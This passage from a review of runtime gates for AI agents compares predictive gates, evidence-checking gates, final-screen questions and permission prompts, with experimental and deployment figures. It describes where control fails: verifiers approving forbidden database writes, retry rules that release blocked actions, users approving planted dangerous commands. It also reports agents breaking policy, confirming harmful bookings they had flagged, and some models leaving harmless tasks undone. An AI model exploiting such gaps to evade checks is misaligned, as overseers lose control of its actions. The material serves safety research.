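*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a much faster gate, which averaged 25 milliseconds per check in the paper's tests, compared with 7 to 19 seconds for SafePred. The paper focuses on harm that builds up over several steps. For example, an agent might find an internal file, move it to a workspace folder, and later create a public link to it. Each step can look routine, but together they expose confidential data.

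DreamGuard converts the task, the latest observation and the proposed action into lists of numbers. A small neural network keeps a fixed-size summary of the run and predicts what the summary will be after the action. The network uses this prediction, which a person couldn't read, to calculate one score for immediate danger and another for danger that is building up.

For the second score, Lin and colleagues trained the network on runs in which they knew where the first hazardous action was. An action *d* steps before it gets the target score

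exp(−(*d* − 1)/1.5), for *d* = 1, 2 or 3.

The target is 1 for the last step before the hazard, about 0.51 for the second-to-last, 0.26 for the third-to-last, and 0 for all earlier steps. This trains the network to recognize sequences that tend to lead to harm.

The gate blocks an action if the immediate score passes one threshold. It also pauses the run if a combination of the immediate score and the recent build-up scores passes another. Lin and colleagues set both thresholds by conformal calibration on safe runs, so it targets the rate of false blocks and does not limit misses.

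On SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risk increases gradually during a run, DreamGuard intervened in 96.3% of unsafe runs and 3.7% of safe ones. It intervened an average of 3.6 steps before the first hazardous action. However, DreamGuard's network had trained on other runs from SafetyDrift. The test set also seems to have been very small, since every detection and false-alarm rate the paper gives for this benchmark is a multiple of 1/27. On three other benchmarks, DreamGuard intervened in 74% to 77% of unsafe runs and 10% to 29% of safe ones.

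Stopping an agent three steps before the hazard also means blocking an action that is still harmless, and the agent might have changed course without help. Early intervention is easiest to justify if the gate would probably miss the hazardous action itself.

One of DreamGuard's tests isolates the effect of the forecast, which mainly reduced interruptions of safe runs. Lin and colleagues compared the full system with a version that scored the current summary of the run instead of the predicted one. On a benchmark called ASSE-Security, the full system intervened in 77% of unsafe runs and the version without the forecast in 76%. But the version without the forecast also interrupted 25% of safe runs, compared with 10% for the full system.

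Lin and colleagues also ran a live GPT-5.1 agent on 100 cases from the same benchmark. Without a guardrail, the agent had a safety rate of 19% on the 48 unsafe cases and completed 94% of the 52 harmless ones. With DreamGuard, the figures were 73% and 90%. With TS-Guard, which the paper classes among gates that judge the current action without forecasting, they were 67% and 90%, so the two guardrails differed by only three unsafe cases. DreamGuard's thresholds were calibrated for this test to allow alarms on up to 60% of safe runs, so the calibration did not guarantee a completion rate as high as the 90% measured.

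SafePred did much worse here than in its own designers' tests. It raised the safety rate from 19% to 42% but reduced task completion from 94% to 67%. The tasks and the underlying agent were different, and a competing system's designers ran the comparison. Still, the improvement in task completion from the earlier tests may not carry over to other settings.

### Optional advice and enforced checks

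Zhao and colleagues tested how much it matters whether an agent must obey a prediction. They compared agents without an external predictor, agents that could ask for a prediction and ignore it, and agents whose actions had to pass a gate based on the prediction. The gate returned risky actions for revision and checked each new version. In the main tests, the same LLM served as both agent and predictor, and it predicted consequences in a single response, as in SafePred.

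One environment, HarnessAudit, consists of digital workflows with limits on which tools and data the agent may use and where it may send information. Its safety score starts at 100 and falls with each violation, and its completion score gives partial credit.

| Agent model | Safety: no prediction | Safety: optional advice | Safety: enforced | Completion: no prediction | Completion: optional advice | Completion: enforced |
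|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81 | 73.40 | 85.10 | 83.63 | 84.42 | 82.41 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.51 | 70.12 | 72.20 | 88.07 | 88.21 | 88.16 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.41 | 62.54 | 74.50 | 85.69 | 84.22 | 77.26 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.51 | 75.12 | 78.29 | 89.81 | 83.31 | 85.15 |

Enforced prediction raised the safety scores of all four models. Qwen gained 8.3 points in safety with little loss in completed work. GLM gained 10.1 points in safety but lost 8.4 in completion. Average token use per task rose 6.31-fold, from about 135,000 to 850,000.

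Some of the smaller differences could be noise. Zhao and colleagues repeated the Qwen test with two other LLMs as predictors and measured a new baseline without predictions each time. The three baselines for the same agent were 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8, so a difference of about two points can arise without any change in the gate. Gemini's gain of 2.7 points is not much larger. Qwen's gain from the enforced gate was smaller when the other two models made the predictions, at 2.7 and 3.7 points.

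Optional advice made Qwen less safe in all three tests, by 3.4 to 5.9 points. The recorded reasoning of some agents suggests why. They had already prepared an action when they asked for a forecast, and they treated a risk score of zero as confirmation. One agent submitted a compliance report unchanged after such a forecast, and the evaluator recorded a violation of an access rule in that run. The forecast may have replaced checks the agent would otherwise have made.

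Agents asked for advice in 25% to 47% of the digital workflows, and afterward they changed their next proposed action about nine times out of ten. But the recorded rate at which advice turned an unsafe action into a safe one was only 0% to 20%, depending on the model. Measuring only how often agents react to forecasts would therefore greatly overestimate the value of the forecasts.

The results were worse in IS-Bench, a set of simulated household tasks. With enforced prediction, the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini, but fell from 28% to 21% for GLM and by smaller amounts for the other two models. The checks roughly tripled token use. When advice was optional, agents rarely asked for it, and GPT-5.6-Terra never did.

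### Safety scores that rise when work stops

A gate can improve a safety score by stopping the right actions or simply by stopping many actions. To separate these effects, Zhao and colleagues altered the feedback from the enforced gate. They replaced the explanation with irrelevant text, for example, or reversed the prediction so that risky actions appeared safe and safe ones risky. In another version, which they call the sandbox condition, the gate ran the action in a copy of the environment and used the actual result. With Qwen as the agent in the digital workflows, the scores were:

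| Feedback | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction and no gate | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Real prediction | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed prediction | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Actual result from a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Irrelevant feedback, such as a remark that the workspace contains folders and documents, scored 3.46 points higher on safety than the real explanation but reduced completion by 10.49 points. In this condition, the gate still used the real risk judgment to decide which actions to block, and only the agent lost the explanation, so the result doesn't show that predictions are useless for safety. The agent didn't need to understand the prediction to get a high safety score, but it did need the explanation to find another way to do the task. For example, the cleanup agent may give up if the gate tells it only "no", but if the gate adds that a nightly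 job reads the directory, the agent can delete the files that the job doesn't use.

Reversed predictions gave the highest safety score, even though the gate was making the wrong decisions. Most proposed actions in such workflows are harmless, so a gate that blocks actions that look safe stops most of the work, and the agent breaks few rules because it does very little. With Gemini, reversed predictions produced a perfect safety score of 100 but a completion score of 4.7.

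A higher safety score is therefore poor evidence that a gate's forecasts are accurate, unless the agent also keeps completing its tasks. With real predictions, Qwen gained 8.3 points in safety and lost only 1.2 in completion, which is encouraging. GLM's result is harder to interpret because its safety gain may come partly from doing less. Zhao and colleagues didn't test a gate that blocked the same number of actions at random, which would have been a useful comparison.

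The explanations mattered more for Gemini. When its feedback was empty, irrelevant or partly unreadable, both its safety and completion scores fell. For GLM, as for Qwen, these changes raised safety and lowered completion.

### When the check runs the action first

The sandbox condition resembles the experiment by Qian and colleagues, because it replaces a possibly mistaken prediction with the action's actual result in a copy of the environment. For Gemini, this raised the safety score from 72.2 to 82.4 and completion from 88.2 to 89.7, which suggests that inaccurate predictions had lowered its scores. For Qwen and GLM, safety fell by less than a point, so better information about the next step did not make them safer.

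A sandbox shows the result of one action, judged by the rules that the available checks cover. The agent must still use that result in later decisions, and it may fail to. A household case from Zhao and colleagues shows how a gate can allow an action it has already blocked as dangerous, even though the danger remains. An agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug next to a live power strip. The gate blocked the action and advised the agent to switch off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulated strip could not be switched off, and it then proposed pouring the water again. This time the predictor put the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, although it noted that the strip still had power. The gate allowed the action, and the run failed both its safety check and its task.

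The second attempt was no safer than the first. A gate that recorded why it had blocked the first attempt, like the one in Ray's model of retries, could have required evidence that the danger was gone.

### Predictions further ahead

Zhao and colleagues also tested predictions separately from their effect on agents. They gave predictors the beginning of a recorded run and a proposed action, then asked whether that action or a particular later one would break a safety rule. The predictions went as far as the sixth action in the digital workflows and the third in the household tasks, counting the proposed action as the first.

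Several models detected a much smaller share of risky actions at later steps than at the first, even when their overall accuracy stayed about the same. The decline was not always steady, and some models recovered at later steps. Predicting one step at a time did not reliably help. At the sixth action, with the task's rules available, Qwen3.5-27B had higher overall accuracy with this method than with direct prediction but caught fewer of the risky actions. Giving the predictor the full rules, instead of general guidance or rules from other tasks, could improve detection.

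These tests measure whether a predictor can foresee a later risky action, so the predictor has to guess both what the agent will do and what the action will cause. Poor performance on them may not matter much for the cleanup agent, because a gate that fails to foresee the deletion five commands in advance can still stop the deletion when the agent proposes it.

Changing the computer's Python version is a different problem because the damage appears later. By the time a system service fails, it is too late to block the action that caused the failure, so the gate has to predict the delayed effects of an action that looks useful now. Zhao and colleagues' test of later actions does not measure this ability directly, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks mostly cover immediate violations and contain little delayed or cumulative harm.

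## Experiments on gates that hold an agent's actions

Before an action takes effect, a gate can check facts that should already be true, such as whether the customer asked for a cancellation, whether company policy allows it, or whether an agent has read the code it is about to change. The gate can then hold the action without predicting what it will do. Experiments on such gates had mixed results. With one gate, an agent that handles phone problems reliably solved twice as many tasks. With another, agents fixed more software bugs. A third did not measurably reduce forbidden changes to a database.

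### The parts of a working gate

The first part of a gate is its trigger. JevAct's trigger covers write calls and hand-offs, in which the agent ends its attempt by transferring the customer to a person or saying that nothing more can be done. Transfers are easy to detect because they are tool calls. To detect an agent saying that nothing more can be done, JevAct searches for typical phrases, and a model then confirms what the message means. ECLoop, the gate that Xu and colleagues built for programming agents, checks edits and finished patches. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) put gates in front of every tool call that would change a customer-service database.

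The gates base their decisions on different evidence. For a write call, JevAct reads the policy, the conversation, the results of earlier tool calls and the proposed call. Im's gate reads a shortened version of the conversation. ECLoop turns the log of commands and outputs into a list of events, such as the agent opening certain lines of a file or a test failing, and checks that list for the required events. It ignores what the agent says about its own work.

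*Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment on a live database in which the data changed between the check and the write. No evidence gathered beforehand was enough. A condition inside the write, which the database tests as it makes the change, protected only the facts included in that condition.

JevAct uses code to check dates, amounts and counts, because code is the most predictable way to judge evidence. It sends questions about the conversation to Kev-27B, a model that gives a probability for each of several fixed answers and writes no text. JevAct counts an answer as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 5% or less, so it lets an action through when the answer is uncertain. A formula then combines the answers. For example, the airline's policy allows a cancellation if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline canceled the flight,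 the ticket is in business class, or insurance covers the reason. The formula requires at least one of these, along with the customer's request and confirmation.

Agreement between repeated runs is a poor indicator that an answer is correct. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) ran an agent ten times on each of 100 questions that required it to look up facts, and compared the model's internal states partway through. When the states were similar, the agent behaved more uniformly, but the similarity did not distinguish right answers from confidently wrong ones. Telling the agent to commit to a strategy made its behavior more uniform than adding neutral text of the same length did, but it did not make the answers more accurate.

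An LLM often writes the checks from a policy or a task description, and its mistakes can make the gate let the agent commit too early. JevAct's checklist for phone problems includes enabling roaming, which matters only if the customer is traveling. Without a special instruction, the LLM wrote a question that counted the step as settled if "the user is not traveling", so the step looked settled even when nobody had asked whether the customer was traveling. The designers had to tell the LLM not to treat a condition as ruled out when nobody had discussed it. Another danger is that someone rewrites the requirements after a failed check, so the system in *PRIME* (2026) locks them before the first check runs.

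When a check fails, the agent needs feedback it can use. JevAct lists the violations and tells the agent to correct the call, ask the customer for missing information, or explain why it cannot help. The feedback appears for one reply only, so old criticisms don't pile up. ECLoop shows the agent a current list of missing evidence throughout the task. The gate in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* reports whether the evidence is missing or present but unusable, for instance because it is out of date. Blocking can also make an agent stop too early, so the system in *PRIME* points the agent to the checks that are still open. In one setting, the system runs those checks itself when the agent stops.

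### When the retries run out

A gate also needs a rule for an agent that keeps proposing the same action. Im compared three such rules with no gate. The mildest gate recorded a failed check and let the write go ahead. The middle one sent the objection back to the agent, allowed up to two new drafts, and then let the last draft through. The strictest blocked a write that still failed, ended the episode and handed the customer to a person.

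| Gate | Retries after a failed check | If they run out |
|---|---|---|
| JevAct, write calls | Two revisions | The next proposal commits without a check |
| JevAct, hand-offs | One revision | The next proposal commits without a check |
| ECLoop | Three holds on the same target | The action commits, and the log records the missing evidence |
| Im's middle gate | Two new drafts | The last draft commits |
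| Im's strictest gate | Two new drafts | The gate blocks the write and ends the episode |

A gate that eventually releases the action depends on the agent acting on the feedback. With the 90% check from the earlier cleanup example, the average value is 0.52 per directory if the gate blocks deletions permanently. If the agent resubmits every blocked deletion unchanged and the gate eventually releases it, all the deletions go through and the average value falls to −2.13, slightly worse than having no check.

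Eventual release makes more sense for an edit in a programmer's copy of the code, where a bad edit is easy to reverse and permanently blocking a good one would leave the repair unfinished. The rule can also depend on the action. A gate could let the cleanup agent's file moves go ahead after two objections but keep blocking any deletion it objects to.

Ending the episode protects the database but turns a repeated false alarm into a failed task. How much this matters depends on whether a person actually takes over. In Im's benchmark nobody did, so a needed change that the gate blocked counted as an error.

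### JevAct on customer-service tasks

The main tests in *Think Before You Act* used tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer under a written policy. In its 50 airline tasks, the agent books, cancels and changes flights. In its 114 telecom tasks, the agent's work includes guiding customers through repairs on their own phones. Each agent attempted every task three times with JevAct and three times without it. A task counts as solved only if the final database and the required messages to the customer are correct.

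These are the shares of tasks that the agents solved in all three runs, for the six models tested in both areas:

| Agent model | Telecom without JevAct | Telecom with JevAct | Airline without JevAct | Airline with JevAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.4% | 17.5% | 36% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.5% | 80.7% | 72% | 76% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28.1% | 34.2% | 48% | 44% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 28.9% | 51.8% | 42% | 50% |
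| Qwen3.8-27B | 57.9% | 81.6% | 74% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.5% | 68.4% | 68% | 66% |

Two further models attempted only the telecom tasks, and both improved. Across all eight models, the share of tasks completed successfully in all three runs rose by an average of 16.9 percentage points. The airline results were mixed: four models improved and two got worse. The largest airline change was five tasks, each worth two percentage points. The gate also sent back few proposals from some models, including about 12 from Claude Opus 4.6 in 150 airline runs.

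A third test used 800 tool-use tasks with no written policy. JevAct checked only whether the agent was stopping at an error it could fix, and whether anyone had asked for the change it was about to make. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose for all nine models, by 0.1 to 9.6 points. But the share solved in at least one run fell for five of them, so the gate made these models more consistent without extending what they could do.

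Agents fail the telecom tasks mainly by giving up too early, and JevAct checked hand-offs only in those tasks. Much of its best result may therefore come from keeping the agent working, which is nearly the opposite of holding back a dangerous action.

### What else could explain the gain

Unlike an agent without JevAct, an agent with it gets information drawn from the policy, additional attempts, and a prompt to reconsider. Any of these could raise its score even if the gate flagged the wrong proposals.

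In the airline tests, with a single run per task, GPT-4.1 solved 50% of tasks without a gate, 72% with the full gate, 68% with only the code checks and 57% with only the judge's questions. As a control, a dummy gate that flagged every write once, regardless of content, left the score at 50%. In a repeat with three runs per task and another model playing the customer, the share of tasks GPT-4.1 solved in all three runs rose from 26% without a gate to 28% with the dummy gate and 40% with the real one. The content of the checks therefore mattered for GPT-4.1, but apparently not for gpt-oss-120b, whose success rose from 32% to 42% with the real gate, the dummy gate or flags placed at random.

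*Think Before You Act* reports no such control for the telecom tasks, where the gain was largest. It also reports that the telecom gain disappeared when gpt-oss-120b played the customer instead of GPT-4.1. Success in all three runs then changed by −1.8 points (95% confidence interval −7.9 to +4.4). The gain may therefore not carry over to real customers.

The smaller judge, Kev-9B, made the same decision as Kev-27B on 97% of 609 recorded hand-offs, and its decisions were no better overall. Yet with the smaller judge, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 97.4% of telecom tasks in all three runs, compared with 80.7% with the larger one, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 94.7%, compared with 68.4%. Apparently, something other than the quality of the judgments can change these scores by as much as the gate's average gain.

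A mediocre judge may be good enough for this job because an unnecessary phone repair usually takes only a few minutes. In the same recordings, Kev-27B flagged 319 of the 533 repairs that the customer needed and the agent had not tried, but it also flagged 193 of the 245 repairs that the customer did not need. A gate on payments would need to raise fewer false alarms.

The designers had also used 74 of the 114 telecom tasks to decide which checklist steps to drop, and they revised the checklist after reviewing results. JevAct may therefore perform worse on tasks that weren't used to design it.

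For write calls, the judge has the opposite weakness and misses most of the wrong ones. On 260 airline calls with known answers, its questions flagged 32 of the 101 wrong calls and only 2 of the 159 right ones. Of the wrong calls, 42 broke none of the rules that the questions check, because the questions cover the airline's policy but not everything the customer wanted, such as which flight to change to.

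### ECLoop and software repairs

ECLoop checks whether a programming agent has investigated enough to edit or submit code. At the start of a task, an LLM reads the bug report and the structure of the code, then lists what the agent should observe first. For example, the agent might have to inspect every function that calls the one it wants to change. That function isn't known yet, so ECLoop looks up its callers when the agent proposes an edit, then checks the log to see whether the agent has opened them. If any remain unopened, ECLoop holds the edit and lists them.

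The LLM only suggests conditions, and ECLoop drops any that it cannot tie to particular code and check by a fixed rule. The LLM can still leave out an important condition, especially when the bug report is vague. Because the same model drives the agent, the agent may overlook the same thing. ECLoop can verify that the agent opened a file, but not that the agent understood it.

Xu and colleagues tested ECLoop on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with hidden tests for checking whether a repair works. They ran each of two models in both a minimal agent program and OpenAI's Codex CLI.

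| Agent program and model | Solved without ECLoop | Solved with ECLoop | Solved only with ECLoop | Solved only without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent, GPT-5-mini | 56.2% | 68.0% | 68 issues | 9 issues |
| mini-swe-agent, MiniMax-M2.5 | 75.8% | 80.6% | 33 issues | 9 issues |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5-mini | 40.4% | 50.8% | 68 issues | 16 issues |
| Codex CLI, MiniMax-M2.5 | 74.8% | 79.8% | 35 issues | 10 issues |

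All four gains are too large to be due to chance. Token use also fell by 1.4% to 12.1%, even counting the LLM call that writes the conditions, whereas the prediction-based gates in the previous section used far more tokens than an agent without a gate. The checks ECLoop makes during a run need no LLM, and Xu and colleagues think ECLoop saves tokens by turning the agent away from unpromising edits early.

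The experiments also compared ECLoop with Self-Refine, in which the model reviews its finished patch and revises it up to three times. Self-Refine solved 54.8% of issues with GPT-5-mini and 74.0% with MiniMax-M2.5, slightly fewer than the agent alone. This fits the idea that a check helps more before the agent has built on a mistake, but it doesn't prove it, because Self-Refine also lacked ECLoop's list of required evidence.

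A further test on 100 issues comes closer to isolating the effect of holding actions. The full system solved 68 issues. The agent solved 58 when it still saw the list of missing evidence but ECLoop never held an action, and 63 when ECLoop held actions but did not keep the list in view. Replacing the separate conditions with a summary in ordinary language also reduced the number solved to 58. With 100 issues, a difference of five could easily be due to chance, but the results suggest that showing the agent the list without holding its actions was not enough to get the full benefit.

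Xu and colleagues blame the few lost issues on the release rule. The agent kept proposing an edit without the required evidence, used up its three holds, and then committed a wrong patch. An agent's results also vary between runs, so some of these losses would probably have happened without a gate.

In these tests, the agents worked on code that anyone could restore, and a hasty edit counted as a success if it passed the hidden tests. ECLoop's results are good evidence that holding an action can make an agent investigate more and repair more, but they provide little evidence about whether it prevents irreversible harm.

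### Gates that did not prevent forbidden writes

Im ran 2,160 episodes on tau2-bench, covering the 50 airline tasks and 40 tasks from an online shop. Im counted a write as a premature commitment only in tasks where the correct response was to change nothing. Canceling a ticket against policy therefore counted, but making a permitted change with the wrong details did not.

Without a gate, the agents made such writes in 60 of 540 episodes (11.1%). Of these, 58 were in the 300 airline episodes (19.3%) and 2 were in the 240 shop episodes (0.8%). Airline policies give many reasons to refuse a request, and the tasks tempt the agent to ignore them, while few of the shop's tasks call for a refusal.

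None of the differences between the strictest gate and no gate was statistically significant after Im corrected for the number of comparisons. The published counts imply that premature commitments fell from 60 to 54, while cases where the agent failed to make a needed change rose by 36. Given the uncertainty, the gate may have helped or harmed somewhat, but it clearly did not come close to stopping forbidden writes.

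Under the strictest rule, a write can commit only after the gate's verifier approves it, so the verifier must have approved all 54. The verifier was GPT-4.1 mini, which had the full policy in its instructions and was also one of the two agent models.

A separate test suggests that such errors are common among LLM judges. Im and a colleague labeled 120 finished episodes and confirmed 11 forbidden writes. GPT-4.1 mini, reading the conversation afterward, approved all 11, with or without the policy. Given the full conversation, it approved 10 without the policy and 11 with it. The larger GPT-4.1 approved 9 or 10. These conversations often ended politely and smoothly, with no sign of a mistake unless one checked the policy.

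GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, passed 6 of the 11 without the policy and none with it. With the policy, however, it also failed 40 of the 55 episodes that the two people considered entirely correct. A judge this strict would block most legitimate work if used as a gate. A simple program caught all 11 by comparing whether a write had occurred with whether the task called for one. This was inevitable, because the labels counted only unexpected writes and the program took the expected answer from the benchmark. A company would have to specify whether each type of request calls for a write.

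### A fact beyond the cut

To find out why valid changes failed, Im traced individual episodes. In one, a customer asked to change an order. The policy allowed the change if the order was still pending, and the agent looked it up and found that it was. The agent then drafted the correct write.

The verifier received only the 20 most recent messages, each cut to its first 800 characters. The order's status, which the agent had seen, appeared at character 950 of the lookup result, so it was cut off. The verifier rejected the draft five times, objecting from the second time on that nothing in the conversation confirmed the pending status. The gate then ended the episode. The LLM judge later passed the conversation, although the customer never got the change.

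In another episode, the messages were so long that the gate reduced its window from 20 to 8. This removed the step where the customer had proved their identity. The verifier flagged the customer as unverified, and the agent gave up on a valid cancellation and return.

Such cuts were more common for the shop, where 59.4% of tool results were longer than 800 characters, compared with 27.5% for the airline. This could explain why the strictest gate tended to do the most damage in the shop tests. Im did not fix the verifier and rerun the tests, so it is unclear how much of the overall result the cuts explain. The cuts also explain the rejected valid writes better than they explain the 54 forbidden writes that the verifier approved.

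Both agent models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, date from April 2025. Newer agents may break the rules less often or respond better to objections, so the 11.1% rate is a poor estimate for current systems. The evidence was lost because of a fault in the gate's software, which a better agent would not fix.

### Asking again at the last screen

The simplest gate is a question to the agent just before it commits to an action. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong et al., 2026) tested this with agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. In one task, a colleague's email asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. One page shows that the session takes place in a hot tub at 40 °C. Another shows that Mei is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Neither page contains a warning about the booking, so the agent has to combine the two facts. In the harmless version of the task, the water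 is 32 °C.

General-purpose models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and other developers went ahead with the harmful action in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI did so in at most 3.6%, but they left 16% to 76% of the harmless tasks unfinished.

Zhou and colleagues replayed runs of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash up to the review page, where the next click confirms the booking. They let the agent continue in one copy of each run, and in the other they first asked the agent whether it should carry out the action on the page as it stood. Asking reduced harmful confirmations by 5.3 points when the model worked without extended reasoning and by 11.5 points with it. Completion of the harmless tasks fell by less than 3 points.

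The effect depended on where the agent had read about the person's condition. When the condition appeared in the record on the current screen, the agent answered "stop" in 29% to 45% of harmful tasks, and harmful confirmations fell by 17 to 27 percentage points. When the agent had read about it in the email several screens earlier, it answered "stop" in only 2% to 14%. The overall averages imply that the question made little difference in those cases.

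One reason may be that the agent could no longer see the email. It received the current screenshot, the two before it, and a text record of its replies and actions, but not its earlier reasoning. The body of the email appeared only in a screenshot, which had usually dropped out of the input by the time the agent reached the review page. Unless the agent had written down that Mei was pregnant, it then had to judge the booking without that decisive fact. In another test, Zhou and colleagues showed models all the pages of a task at once. With extended reasoning, the models answered "stop" for 90% to 97% of harmful tasks and 9% to 15% of harmless ones.

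A standing instruction, which the agent already has when it reads the email, worked better than the late question. One sentence telling the agent to check the screen for anything unsafe before acting reduced harmful actions from 77.6% to 55.5% without extended reasoning, and from 50.0% to 28.3% with it. The two tests are not strictly comparable, since the replays include only runs that reached the review page.

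In at least 63% of the harmful runs with extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote down the conflict but still confirmed the action. A reminder is of little use to an agent that has already identified the problem, but an enforced gate could block the click whenever the agent's own answer is "stop".

### Why the results differ

JevAct and Im's strictest gate allow the closest comparison because both were tested with GPT-4.1 on the 50 airline tasks. With JevAct, the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose by ten percentage points. With Im's gate, the number of forbidden writes stayed the same, and the agent was right slightly less often about whether to write. The difference in results must therefore come from the gates, the simulated customers, the measures or chance.

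The two tests measured different things. JevAct's score rises when the agent corrects a baggage count or picks the right flight. Im's measure doesn't count such corrections, because the agent was right to write and only the content was wrong. A gate could therefore do well by one measure and have no effect by the other.

The gates also differed in whether they used code or an LLM as the judge. JevAct left everything it could to code, and for GPT-4.1 the code checks alone produced most of the gain. ECLoop judges its evidence entirely by fixed rules. Im's gate used a small LLM to interpret the whole policy. This pattern favors code, but no experiment has compared the two kinds of judge on the same tasks with the same evidence.

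Missing evidence can cause either kind of error, depending on whether a gate blocks or allows an action when it is uncertain. Im's verifier required proof that the order was pending, so it falsely blocked the action when that fact was lost. The agent in the spa task proceeded unless it found a reason to stop, so losing the pregnancy record led to a miss. JevAct also allows an action when its judge is uncertain, which helps explain its few false alarms and its many misses on write calls.

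The retry rules determine how much these errors matter. If Im's strictest gate had released the last draft, as the middle one did, the customer would have received the order change. But that rule would also release a forbidden write if the agent kept proposing it. Releasing actions was acceptable in JevAct and ECLoop because their tests scored completed work, and most of the mistakes they let through caused a single task to fail.

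How much a gate can help depends on the mix of tasks. Without ECLoop, GPT-5-mini failed 219 of the 500 software issues, which left much room for improvement. In Im's shop tasks, even a perfect gate could have prevented only 2 forbidden writes in 240 episodes, while every valid change was one that a gate could wrongly block.

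## What records and incidents from deployed agents show

Experiments cannot show how common harmful actions are in real use, because their designers decide how often the tasks could lead an agent to do harm. Evidence from real use comes mostly from companies that sell agents and from people whose data an agent destroyed. The companies can count their agents' actions, but they have a commercial interest in the results. The people who lost data describe the harm in detail but leave out what went well.

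### How often agents do something irreversible

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on two sets of records from late 2025 and early 2026. One is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that agents made through the company's API, which other companies' software uses to access its models. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the calls. About 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.

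The 0.8% of calls that were irreversible amount to about 8,000 in the sample. If they were spread evenly, an agent that made 100 calls would have a 55% chance of making at least one, but they are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work. Nearly half of all calls in the sample came from software engineering, where programmers can usually restore an earlier version of a file.

The figure has other limits, most of which Anthropic lists. It covers only one company's models, and jobs with many small steps contribute more calls than short jobs. Claude could not tell real actions from simulated ones. It also tended to see human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is an upper bound. Reversibility is hard to judge from a single call, because deleting a directory looks the same whether or not a backup exists.

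### From approving to watching

The other records come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which by default asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

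Anthropic interprets this as people shifting from approving each step to watching for trouble. It adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction.

Watching an agent works well for catching a mistake that develops over many reversible steps. It is much less effective against a single irreversible command, which may finish before the user has read it. The agent can also stop on its own. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but only 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting.

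### When approval becomes habit

Most permission prompts are for harmless commands, so a user soon learns that "yes" is almost always the right answer. After dozens of prompts, the user may approve the next one without making the effort to read it, and the gate then delays the agent without providing any check.

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates alone don't show that users were careless, because an attentive person would also approve 97% of the commands if 97% were acceptable. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which is not subject to fatigue, approves about 99% of the actions it examines. Claude Code users did reject 39% of the plans that the agent presented, although people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach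 rather than because it is dangerous.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. One permission prompt in each session showed a planted command that was clearly dangerous. The testers blocked it only 13.6% of the time. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The decline is consistent with habit, but testers who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, which could explain part of it. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people may be more careful with their own data. But the low rate at the start suggests that fatigue is only part of the problem. If the person in the cleanup example caught only 13.6% of harmful deletions, asking would have an expected value of −1.82 per directory, far worse than leaving the directory alone.

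Limited independent evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of the prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which studied software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the work rather than from growing trust. This is a reason to doubt Anthropic's suggestion that the rise in automatic approval reflects steadily growing trust.

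Users who read approval prompts carefully could still miss a danger, because the prompt may leave out the fact that matters. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an ordinary-looking command that builds a program containing malicious outside code. The code reads the user's login key, and nothing in the prompt would reveal this.

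Many users turn off permission prompts for some or all actions. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python", which would include scripts that delete files.

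### Classifiers that replace the person

Both companies now offer gates in which a model decides whether an action goes ahead. In Claude Code's auto mode, file reads and edits inside the project go ahead without review, and a classifier checks most other actions. A fast first stage blocks anything suspicious, and a slower second stage rechecks what the first blocked. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of acceptable actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. The second stage also let through some dangerous actions that the first had blocked, which raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

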